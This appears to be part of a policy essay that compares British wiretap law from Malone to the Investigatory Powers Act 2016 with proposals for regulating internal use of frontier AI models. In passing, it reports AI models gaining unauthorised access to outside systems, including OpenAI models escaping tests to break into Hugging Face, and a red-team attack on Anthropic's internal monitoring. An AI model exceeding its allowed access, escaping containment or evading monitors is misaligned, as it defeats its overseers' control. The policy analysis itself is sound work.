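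## What did Parliament fix after Malone, and what did it miss?

Parliament responded to *Malone* with the Interception of Communications Act 1985, which came into force in April 1986. The Act made it a crime to tap a public telephone line without a warrant and turned many of the Home Office's rules into law. But it did not cover internal telephone networks or hidden microphones, and it left ministers with very broad powers over international calls. A separate 1984 Act let ministers order telephone companies to hand over call records in bulk, a practice they kept secret until 2015.

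### What changed in 1985

Section 1 of the 1985 Act made it an offence for anyone to intentionally intercept a letter or a call on a public network, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The main exceptions were for people who obeyed a Secretary of State's warrant, reasonably believed that the sender or recipient had consented, or were running the postal or telephone service. This ended the position Megarry had described, in which tapping was lawful because nothing prohibited it.

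A minister could issue a warrant only if he considered it necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for safeguarding the country's economic well-being. The economic ground applied only to information about people outside the British Islands. No judge took part in the decision. In urgent cases, a senior official could sign with the minister's express authority, but that warrant expired after two working days unless the minister renewed it.

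Much of this simply wrote down what the Home Office already did:

| | Rules in 1980 | Act of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved a police tap? | The Home Secretary | A Secretary of State, in practice still the Home Secretary |
| How long did a police warrant last? | Two months, then a month at a time | The same |
| Who could redefine serious crime? | Ministers | Only Parliament |
| Was tapping without a warrant a crime? | Megarry and ministers disagreed | Yes |
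| Who heard complaints? | The Home Secretary | A tribunal of lawyers |
| Who reviewed the system? | Lord Diplock, without statutory powers | A senior judge, with a legal right to documents |

The Act defined serious crime by combining the tests that Home Secretaries had adopted over the years: a likely three-year sentence, violence, large financial gain, or many people acting together. This preserved the existing rule but changed its effect, because ministers had added some of these tests by announcement and now needed a new Act to add another.

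In some ways the Act was looser than the 1980 rules. It required the minister only to consider whether the police could reasonably get the information in another way, and it did not require a good prospect of an arrest and conviction. Officials could keep applying the stricter tests, but only as a matter of policy.

### The tribunal and the Commissioner

Anyone who believed their communications had been intercepted could complain to a tribunal of five experienced lawyers. The tribunal could cancel a warrant, order officials to destroy recordings and award compensation. It gave no reasons for its decisions, and nobody could challenge them in court. Whitelaw had told MPs in 1981 that excluding the ordinary courts would be extraordinary in Britain. Four years later the government excluded them, which suggests he had overstated the conflict between secrecy and legislation.

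The tribunal's main weakness was that it investigated only warrants. If it found no warrant, or a warrant that complied with the Act, it told the complainant only that there had been no breach. People therefore received the same answer whether nobody had tapped their telephone, the police had tapped it lawfully, or someone had tapped it illegally without a warrant.

The Commissioner, a senior judge, took over the kind of review Lord Diplock had carried out. Officials and telephone companies had to give him whatever documents he needed. He reported every year to the Prime Minister, who had to publish the report but could remove sensitive passages. But like Diplock, he could not tell whether people were bypassing the system. In a report quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Halford v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the first Commissioner said that he could not easily find out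 about unlawful interception and that this was "a job for the police".

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008) quotes Sir Thomas Bingham, who became Commissioner in 1992, on his methods. He visited the departments and agencies involved and inspected a significant number of warrants, some that he chose at random and others that officials thought he should see. He found mistakes but no deliberate evasion. Later Commissioners reached similar conclusions and considered new warrants justified even as the number generally rose. The Act gave tapping a firmer legal basis, but there is little sign that it reduced the amount of tapping.

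The Act also made it harder for people to discover a tap by accident. In almost all court cases, section 9 barred evidence or questions suggesting that a minister had issued a warrant or that an official had tapped a line illegally. If this rule had applied in 1978, Malone's lawyers probably could not have asked about the entry in the police officer's notebook, and he might never have proved that the police had listened to him.

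### Alison Halford's office telephone

Alison Halford became an Assistant Chief Constable of Merseyside in 1983, which made her the most senior policewoman in the country. Over the next seven years she applied for promotion eight times without success. In 1990 she brought a sex discrimination case against her Chief Constable and the Home Secretary, among others. She came to believe that her force was listening to her calls to gather material for its defence.

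She had two telephones in her office, one for private use. The Chief Constable had assured her she could work on the case while on duty, including by telephone. But both telephones were on the force's internal network, and the 1985 Act covered only licensed systems that a minister had designated as public. When she complained to the tribunal, it told her there had been no breach of the Act. The Home Secretary later wrote to an MP that her complaint about the office telephones was outside both his responsibilities and the Act.

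The government told the European Court of Human Rights that an employer should in principle be able to monitor calls on its telephones without telling the employee. The Court disagreed, finding that Halford could reasonably expect her calls to be private because nobody had warned her they might be monitored. The government accepted that it had no defence if Article 8 applied, because no English law regulated interception on internal networks. The Court unanimously found breaches of Article 8 and of her right to an effective remedy, and awarded her £10,000 for the intrusion.

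She was less successful with her complaint about her home telephone, which was on the public network. An anonymous source had told her that Merseyside officers had been checking transcripts of her calls on that line, but the Court did not think this was enough to show a reasonable likelihood that the police had tapped it.

### Hidden microphones

The 1985 Act did not regulate hidden microphones either. Parliament can hardly have overlooked them, since MPs had been questioning ministers about police bugging for years. In 1984 the Home Office had issued new guidelines that let a chief constable or assistant chief constable authorise a device. The conditions for doing so closely resembled the 1980 conditions for a telephone tap.

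Sultan Khan flew into Manchester in September 1992 with a cousin who was carrying heroin worth almost £100,000. Customs officers found nothing on Khan and released him. In January 1993 he visited a friend in Sheffield whose home the police had bugged, and they recorded him admitting his part in the smuggling. Prosecutors accepted that they had no case without the recording. He received a three-year sentence.

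The House of Lords, then the highest English court, upheld his conviction in 1996. Lord Nolan, who was also the Interception Commissioner, said the lack of a statute on police bugging "seems astonishing". Parliament had regulated telephone tapping in 1985 and MI5's listening devices in 1989, but had not regulated the police's use of such devices.

In *Case of Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the guidelines on bugging were public and limited its use to serious crime. The guidelines were in the House of Commons library, and the Home Office would supply them on request. The Court held that they were neither binding nor directly accessible to the public, and found a breach of Article 8. It did not find that using the recording had made the trial unfair.

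Parliament gave police bugging a statutory basis in the Police Act 1997. The Act generally required a judge acting as a commissioner to approve a device in someone's home before the police used it. Telephone tapping did not get a similar safeguard for almost another twenty years.

### International calls

An ordinary warrant under the 1985 Act named a person or a set of premises. For communications entering or leaving the British Islands, a minister could instead issue a warrant that named nobody. This warrant described the communications officials could collect, and a separate certificate described the material they could read or listen to.

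The civil liberties organisation Liberty and two Irish groups believed that a Ministry of Defence station in Cheshire had intercepted their calls between 1990 and 1997. They said it could intercept 10,000 telephone channels at once. In 1999, after seeing a television report about the station, they complained to the tribunal and the Director of Public Prosecutions.

The police said they could not complete an investigation until the tribunal replied. The tribunal then reported no breach of the Act. As the groups pointed out, this answer did not reveal whether a warrant existed. The police eventually said they had found no offence.

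The European Court of Human Rights held in 2008 that ministers' discretion to capture international communications had been "virtually unfettered". The government accepted that officials could in principle have intercepted anyone's communications with people outside the British Islands. It said internal manuals had limited which messages officials could examine, share and store, but it had never published those rules.

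The government relied on the statement in *Malone* that legislation need not contain every detailed procedure. The Court replied that administrative rules could make a law foreseeable only to the extent that people knew what was in them. The Commissioner had reported every year that the arrangements were adequate, but he could not reveal their contents. The Court valued his review as a protection against abuse, but the review did not make the rules any clearer to the public. The Court also noted that Germany had published similar rules without apparent harm.

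Britain lost in 1984 because the law did not clearly bind ministers to its rules, even though those rules were public. Parliament then passed a statute, but Britain lost again in 2008 because the statute allowed too much discretion and the detailed rules were secret.

### Bulk records of calls

The Strasbourg court had also condemned the practice of giving metering records to the police, but the 1985 Act did not require the police to get a warrant for them. The Act made it an offence for telephone staff to disclose such records improperly, with exceptions for disclosures to fight crime and protect national security.

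Ministers already had a much wider power over records. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let them give telephone companies "directions of a general character" in the interests of national security or relations with foreign governments. They did not have to show Parliament a direction if they thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests.

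GCHQ first used section 94 to obtain records in bulk in 1998 and did so regularly from 2001, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016). MI5 followed in 2005. The records showed who had communicated with whom, when, where and how, but not what they had said. They included internet use and the locations of mobile phones, and most of them concerned people of no interest to the agencies. About 5 per cent of GCHQ's original intelligence reports relied at least partly on this data.

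The government disclosed the practice in November 2015, while presenting a new surveillance bill to Parliament. Two months earlier, the campaign group Privacy International had added claims about section 94 to its existing case about other bulk data. According to a summary by the barristers' group Matrix Chambers, the tribunal held that the directions were lawful under English law, but that the system had breached Article 8 until the government disclosed it. The public could not have foreseen this use of section 94, and governments had passed up several opportunities to explain it to Parliament, including when they introduced new surveillance legislation in 2000.

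Commissioners had known about the records and visited regularly, but their reviews did not amount to adequate supervision. For example, the Interception Commissioner had checked how staff got access to the data, but not whether ministers had been right to order its collection.

The tribunal considered the system lawful from November 2015, when the agencies published their rules for handling the data and a Commissioner began to supervise it properly. The agencies could keep collecting the same kind of records, and still did not need a warrant to search them. Privacy International objected that directions had no time limit, but the tribunal thought regular reviews and limits on how long the agencies kept the data were enough.

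The Investigatory Powers Tribunal later found, in its *Final Judgment July 2018* (2018), that many of the Foreign Secretaries' earlier directions were unlawful because they handed too much of this power to GCHQ. The directions had left GCHQ to decide which data the companies must provide, so a minister's signature was a weaker check than it appeared.

The 2016 case also concerned large collections of personal data, such as passport, travel and financial records. The agencies relied on their general powers to gather information, and the law did not require a minister to approve each collection. In a 2010 internal policy, MI5 rated its holding of bulk financial data a "HIGH corporate risk" because the public did not expect MI5 to have it. The government acknowledged these collections only in March 2015, and the tribunal held that they too had breached Article 8 until then.

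### The Acts of 2000 and 2016

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 replaced the main parts of the 1985 Act. It required ministers to consider whether a warrant was proportionate as well as necessary, and to publish codes of practice. It also set up the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which could hear complaints about a wider range of surveillance. The new tribunal partly solved Whitelaw's problem of combining secrecy with litigation by hearing legal arguments in public on assumed facts, so the government did not have to reveal whether it had spied on the person complaining.

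Parliament dealt with Halford's problem by extending the law to private networks, but only those connected to a public one. An organisation that intercepted calls on a network it controlled still committed no crime, though a person whose call it had intercepted without lawful authority could sue.

The 2000 Act still had ministers sign warrants and still allowed broad warrants for international communications. In 2011, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)83* closed the Liberty case, which concerned the old Act. Two years later Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively Britain and the United States were collecting communications. Several organisations and journalists then challenged the 2000 Act.

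While their case was in progress, Parliament passed the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. A minister still decides whether to issue a warrant, but a serving or former senior judge must then approve the decision. In an urgent case, the judge can decide up to three working days later. The judge reviews whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, applying the principles courts use when reviewing government decisions.

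This arrangement meets much of Judge Pettiti's concern in 1984 about leaving a minister in sole control. It also largely avoids the risk, raised by the Birkett inquiry, that warrants would become easier to get if more people could sign them, because the judge can block a warrant but cannot issue one that a minister has refused. The Act replaced section 94 with warrants for bulk records that go through the same two stages. The Act also requires the new Investigatory Powers Commissioner to tell people about serious errors that have significantly harmed them, if disclosure is in the public interest.

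In the High Court, Singh and Holgate (2019) rejected Liberty's claim that the 2016 Act's bulk powers were incompatible with the Convention. But during the same litigation, the government disclosed that MI5 had for years failed to properly control how it stored and deleted some intercepted material. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some data unlawfully since late 2014. Detailed legislation and a judge's approval at the start had not prevented this, because MI5 mishandled the material after collecting it.

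The challenge to the 2000 Act reached its final judgment in May 2021, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. All seventeen judges found that the bulk interception system had breached Article 8. The Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three defects:

- A minister had authorised bulk warrants, not a body independent of the government.
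- Applications for warrants had not included the categories of search terms that officials would use.
- Officials had not needed prior internal approval to search for a particular person, for example by email address.

The judges accepted that states could intercept communications in bulk if they had safeguards at every stage. They praised the Commissioner and the tribunal, but did not think review after the event made up for the three defects. In 1984 the Court had not decided whether a minister could approve a tap alone. It now required independent approval, at least for bulk interception. The ruling applied only to the 2000 Act, and Britain had added a requirement for a judge's approval five years earlier.

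### The lesson for laws on AI

*Halford* is the most useful of these cases for AI laws triggered by a model's release. The 1985 Act protected a call on a public network but not the same conversation on an internal one, although the intrusion was just as serious. Lawmakers can make a similar mistake if they treat release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous.

The resemblance is stronger in the European Union, where a company can argue that its internal model falls outside the AI Act altogether, than in California and New York, whose legislatures noticed internal use and deliberately gave it lighter duties. But Halford won her case partly because her employer was a public authority, so someone harmed by a private company's model would not have the same direct claim.

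The 2000 Act also shows how hard it is to choose a better trigger. A law on AI could cover any internal model connected to the internet, much as the Act covered private networks connected to the public system. But OpenAI had intended to isolate the models that broke into Hugging Face, so such a law might not have applied until they escaped. A trigger based on a model's abilities would avoid this problem, but abilities are much harder to define and verify than a connection.

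Section 94 shows a weakness of confidential oversight. For seventeen years, the agencies collected the records under directions that ministers signed using this statutory power. Commissioners inspected some of the results for much of that time, but the public did not know about the collection. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risks could have a similar weakness if officials learned of a worrying practice and legislators did not.

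This comparison is also limited because the British government was hiding its own conduct and could legally order telephone companies to keep quiet. An AI developer can keep trade secrets but has no such power over other companies, and California law protects some of the developer's employees if they report serious dangers. A closer parallel to section 94 would be a government secretly ordering a developer to run an unreleased model on the government's behalf.

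British surveillance law also improved partly because people could take their complaints to the court in Strasbourg. American opponents of internal deployment have no equivalent court, so they would depend more on legislators to notice and correct a weak statute. They might also have less time. Parliament took fifteen years to extend the 1985 Act to internal telephone networks, while an AI company may replace its most capable internal model several times in a year.

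## Should internal use be put under a statutory code?

The British record suggests that a statute can bind the people who hold a secret power and still leave some of what they do unregulated. For unreleased AI models, the strongest case for a statute is for requiring companies to tell regulators about them, because regulators cannot oversee a model they don't know exists. The case for requiring companies to get permission before they use a model is weaker, and most of the proposals avoid such a requirement.

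### The case for a statute

A company cannot relax a statute on its own. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by approving a new version of its own policy, explaining that competitors might continue even if it paused. That concern supports a statute, which would bind competitors too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that the bill would make practices several developers already followed legally binding on all large developers.

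A statute could also help a regulator find out which models exist. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials can demand information only once they know that the law covers a model, but need the information to find that out. California's law, SB 53, does cover internal use, but at a hearing on 10 August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Requiring companies to notify a regulator of each powerful internal model would solve the circular problem and would be a small burden on them.

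Independent review can find problems that a company misses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But Anthropic chose to allow that review. Mission Local reports that when METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face break-in, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A reviewer with statutory powers would not have to accept such terms.

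People harmed by an internal model also need a remedy, and to seek one they must first find out what happened. A code could require the company to tell them and the state. California's SB 53 did not require this for the most serious incident so far. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation.

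State Senator Scott Wiener thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but auditors might well have examined how OpenAI isolated its tests.

Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. A week earlier, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called for an official inquiry into systemic failures, with regulation as its goal. Starting with an inquiry makes sense because members of Congress have had little success asking OpenAI for important records, and a committee can issue subpoenas.

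### The case for caution

Companies have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues accept that if a developer disclosed how much computing power it gave to internal models, rivals might learn of a new training run or feel pressure to speed up. A detailed account of the developer's monitoring could help an attacker, or even the model, avoid detection. A regulator that collected such accounts from every developer would be an obvious target for spies.

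These are good reasons to limit who sees the information, but weaker reasons to have no law. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential material. Developers can also give outsiders access when they want to. Charnock and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which METR compared the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their strongest internal models.

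Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. California's threshold of 10^26 operations may already miss capable models. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, but they admit that the best models may soon score too close to the maximum for the results to mean much. Anthropic argued in its endorsement of SB 53 that regulators should be able to update the rules. This power would help, as long as the statute limited what the regulator could change. Otherwise the code would give officials the kind of open-ended discretion that the Strasbourg court criticised in *Malone*.

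A badly drafted code could slow safety research. Researchers deliberately train models to misbehave and run models that never refuse a request, and the code might treat each of these models as a dangerous deployment. An exemption for small, controlled experiments would solve most of this problem. It is harder to answer the concern, which Charnock and colleagues take from METR, that companies may look less closely if they have to publish what they find.

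Some people who worry about AI risk object to rules that delay release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that when a company uses its newest model internally to build the next one, a model with harmful goals may pass them on, and a test just before the next release may come too late. The essay adds that, during the delay, the public and outside researchers fall further behind what the company has.

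In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to estimate that the internal models led the public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The average was 5.4 points when Brinton accounted for the period when Fable was unavailable, which fits the claim that restrictions on release widen the gap.

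The essay lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules that could have this effect, but its author is "far from confident" that they do more harm than good. Early release can help criminals and rival developers, and SB 53's transparency report seems too light a burden to delay a release for long. The essay recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down as well. This is an argument against laws triggered by release and for a code that regulates internal use at least as strictly as release.

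Company procedures probably prevent some accidents, and they may be sufficient, but the evidence for that is poor. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misalignment before letting staff use it widely, although no law required this, and nobody has reported a death or injury caused by an internal model. But OpenAI's procedures failed to stop its tests after a clear warning, and OpenAI, Anthropic and now Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

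Finally, a government could abuse a power to stop models. The action against Fable 5 in June makes this a serious concern. But the government took that action without any statute on frontier AI, so refusing to pass one would not remove the danger. A law that stated the grounds for stopping a model and provided quick access to a judge might restrain officials better than the present arrangement does.

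### How the objections of 1980 turned out

Whitelaw's main objection, that secrecy and litigation could not be reconciled, proved wrong. Parliament created a tribunal that could hear complaints in private, and tapping continued. But the system had a serious drawback, because complainants usually learned nothing from the answer they received.

AI developers should find disclosure easier to accept than the police do, because a model works just as well if the public knows it exists. Technical details are more sensitive, since leaked information about a flaw in a developer's security could help someone steal its best model, whereas a leaked warrant might ruin one investigation.

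Whitelaw also relied on ministers' accountability to Parliament. The chief executive of an AI company is not accountable to Parliament in this way, so developers cannot use this argument against a statute.

The Birkett inquiry feared that warrants would become easier to get if more people could sign them. The 1985 Act did not test this, because it left the decision with ministers. Judges can now veto warrants, and an outside body that could only veto a model's use in the same way would not make approval easier to get, although a company might later use the approval to defend itself in court.

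Ministers had said the existing procedures worked. The Commissioners' later reports partly support this, but the worst failures occurred in areas the Act did not cover or where ministers used a different power. The Royal Commission had no public evidence of failure when it recommended a statute in 1981, but such evidence already exists for AI.

A statutory code may become outdated. Whitelaw did not emphasise this objection, but the British experience supports it better than any of those he did. Parliament took fifteen years to bring internal telephone networks into the law. A code for AI would need a regulator who could revise technical thresholds, and a deadline for the legislature to review the rest.

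The worries about safety research and about the gap between internal and public models have no parallel in British phone tapping, because the police never had a version of tapping to release to the public.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed list of what outsiders should know. They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. They include models that customers can also use, which is sensible because the work is just as sensitive whichever model does it.

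| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main risk | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, and where their abilities differ | Reveals strategy and may speed up a race | Publish summaries, sometimes after a delay |
| Usage | The tasks models do, and how long they work without human direction | Reveals valuable working methods | Describe uses broadly in public and give regulators the detail |
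| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, other controls and attempts to defeat them | Exposes weaknesses | Redact public reports and share the rest securely |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access and how the company reviews its rules | Embarrasses the company | Let outside reviewers keep some findings confidential |

They recognise that companies may not accept the whole list, so they give priority to four questions:

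- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safety measures apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first question might have exposed the lack of monitoring in OpenAI's hacking tests before the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the company had also said what it was not monitoring.

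Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to make reports longer when the risk has grown and shorter when little has changed. This would save effort, but each company would decide how much to write based on its own judgment of its risk.

A report also proves little if nobody can check it. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would stay on the record. This seems optimistic for a model that never leaves the company, since outsiders may never get the evidence that would contradict the report.

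### When should the duties begin?

Kwon and Casper set out options without choosing between them. A law could apply when a model does important work for the company, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This test is closely tied to the risk, but regulators would depend on the company to say when it was met. Alternatively, the law could apply once a company had used a fixed amount of computing power to run the model. Regulators could check this more easily, but it might cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one.

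The two tests could work together. A company could be required to send the regulator a simple notification when a model passed a computing threshold, and the regulator could then ask what the model was doing and decide whether heavier duties applied.

Because internal models keep changing, Kwon and Casper also consider new assessments whenever a model shows a dangerous ability, takes on a high-stakes task or behaves badly several times. Companies might train models to do well on the official tests without making them safer. Continuous logs and regular inspections would be harder to game, but they would cost more and require officials who could interpret the records.

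For enforcement, they suggest fines proportional to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on releasing a model until the company complies with the rules on internal use. The ban could backfire, because a company that cared mainly about faster research could keep using the model internally, and the gap between its internal and public models would grow.

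Brinton proposes a much simpler rule, that companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. This would close the gap and let everyone see what the companies were using. But it would also reward a company for releasing a model that criminals could misuse, and it would probably prevent useful research on models that are too dangerous to release.

Besides the two internal oversight bodies and the sharing of information with government, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write policies on who may use an internal model and for what, and plan jointly with governments for emergencies. Developers could adopt most of these measures immediately, but they could also abandon them soon afterwards unless a legislature made them compulsory.

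### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face break-in it called for a stronger SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the Act to training and evaluation, the stages at which the break-in developed. For that extension to be enough, California would also have to widen the Act's definition of a critical safety incident to include more near misses. No such amendment appears to have become law yet.

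Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for independent evaluators, better security and a regulator with real powers. The company then took these proposals to Congress in a draft bill, which it circulated privately. Politico published the text in October.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the leaked bill's main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to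 the department.

*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a Chinese-language analysis, describes a clause in the draft that would have barred any other federal body from halting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on its own. The draft would therefore have given the government a formal way to stop a model inside a company, while closing off any other ways that agencies might have found. 陈 adds that no publicly disclosed AI incident, including the break-in at Hugging Face, would have met the threshold for stopping a model.

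Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects the main criticisms:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.
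- The draft would override state laws such as SB 53, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

The last criticism is especially awkward for Anthropic, which had said when it endorsed SB 53 that regulators should be able to update their rules, and in its June policy that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, all of which are particularly relevant to internal models.

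Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. In his statement, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he promised to rewrite the part on state laws and accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it.

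Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. That order is better for internal use if the hearing follows within days. Pausing an internal model delays the company's research but, unlike a ban on sales, doesn't cut off customers who rely on the model. Anthropic's concern that the government could abuse this power is still a good reason to set a short deadline for the hearing.

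### Bills before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, which is much deeper access than any state has. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025 as S. 2938. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

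Kwon and Casper identify a serious flaw in the bill. Its duty to cooperate seems broad enough to cover internal models, but the bill enforces that duty by prohibiting deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could ignore the duty for years if it never released the model.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main rival to Anthropic's draft, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes as the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for outside evaluators. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, so its effect on internal use would depend on whether its duties were at least as strong as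 California's.

Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Anthropic's draft was never introduced. On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the chief executive's latest appeal for federal rules had been poorly received outside his company.

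*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, goes further on review than either bill. It proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, and that independent examiners work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners already on site could notice a new internal model without waiting for a report.

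Experience in US states suggests that a strict bill will struggle to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The 1985 Act likewise mainly wrote down what the Home Office already did. Putting existing practice into law can still be worthwhile if the statute stops the people it regulates from changing the rules.

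### The proposals on four points from *Malone*

Four questions drawn from the case are useful for comparing the proposals. Does the law make clear when it applies? Does someone outside the company authorise the use? Does an independent person review that use? Can the people affected complain, or at least find out? Britain lost in 1984 on the first question alone, and the Court did not decide the others.

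| Proposal | Clear trigger | Separate authoriser | Independent reviewer | Complaint or public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Yes: use for privileged tasks | No | Partly: trusted outsiders receive the details | Yes: regular public reports |
| Kwon and Casper's options | Yes, if lawmakers choose a measurable test | No | Yes: inspections | Partly: whistleblowers and confidential reports |
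| Stix and colleagues | Partly: each company's own policy | No: the board is internal | Partly: agencies receive information | Partly: government learns more, but the public may not |
| OpenAI's request | Partly: adds training and evaluation | No | No | Partly: more reports to the state |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Partly: clear but very narrow grounds for blocking | Partly: a court can stop a model but does not approve it first | Partly: evaluators certify themselves | Partly: incident reports and whistleblower protection |
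| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Partly: broad duty, but enforced only at release | No, for internal use | Yes: the Department of Energy | Partly: yearly updates to Congress |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Yes: official hazard levels | Partly: government sets the safeguards | Yes: examiners inside the company | Partly: penalties for hiding known risks |
| Brinton's rule | Yes: public release | No | No | Yes: the public can use the same model |

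The Brennan Center's principle would meet the first test if lawmakers turned it into a definite threshold, and a congressional inquiry would help with the fourth.

No proposal fully provides a separate authoriser, partly because internal models change too often for an official to approve each version or task. But a code could require outside approval only for a few decisions, such as whether to keep using a model after it reaches OpenAI's "Critical" rating or an equivalent level set by law. Those decisions should be rare enough for an outsider to examine properly, and a company's own judgement is hardest to trust on them.
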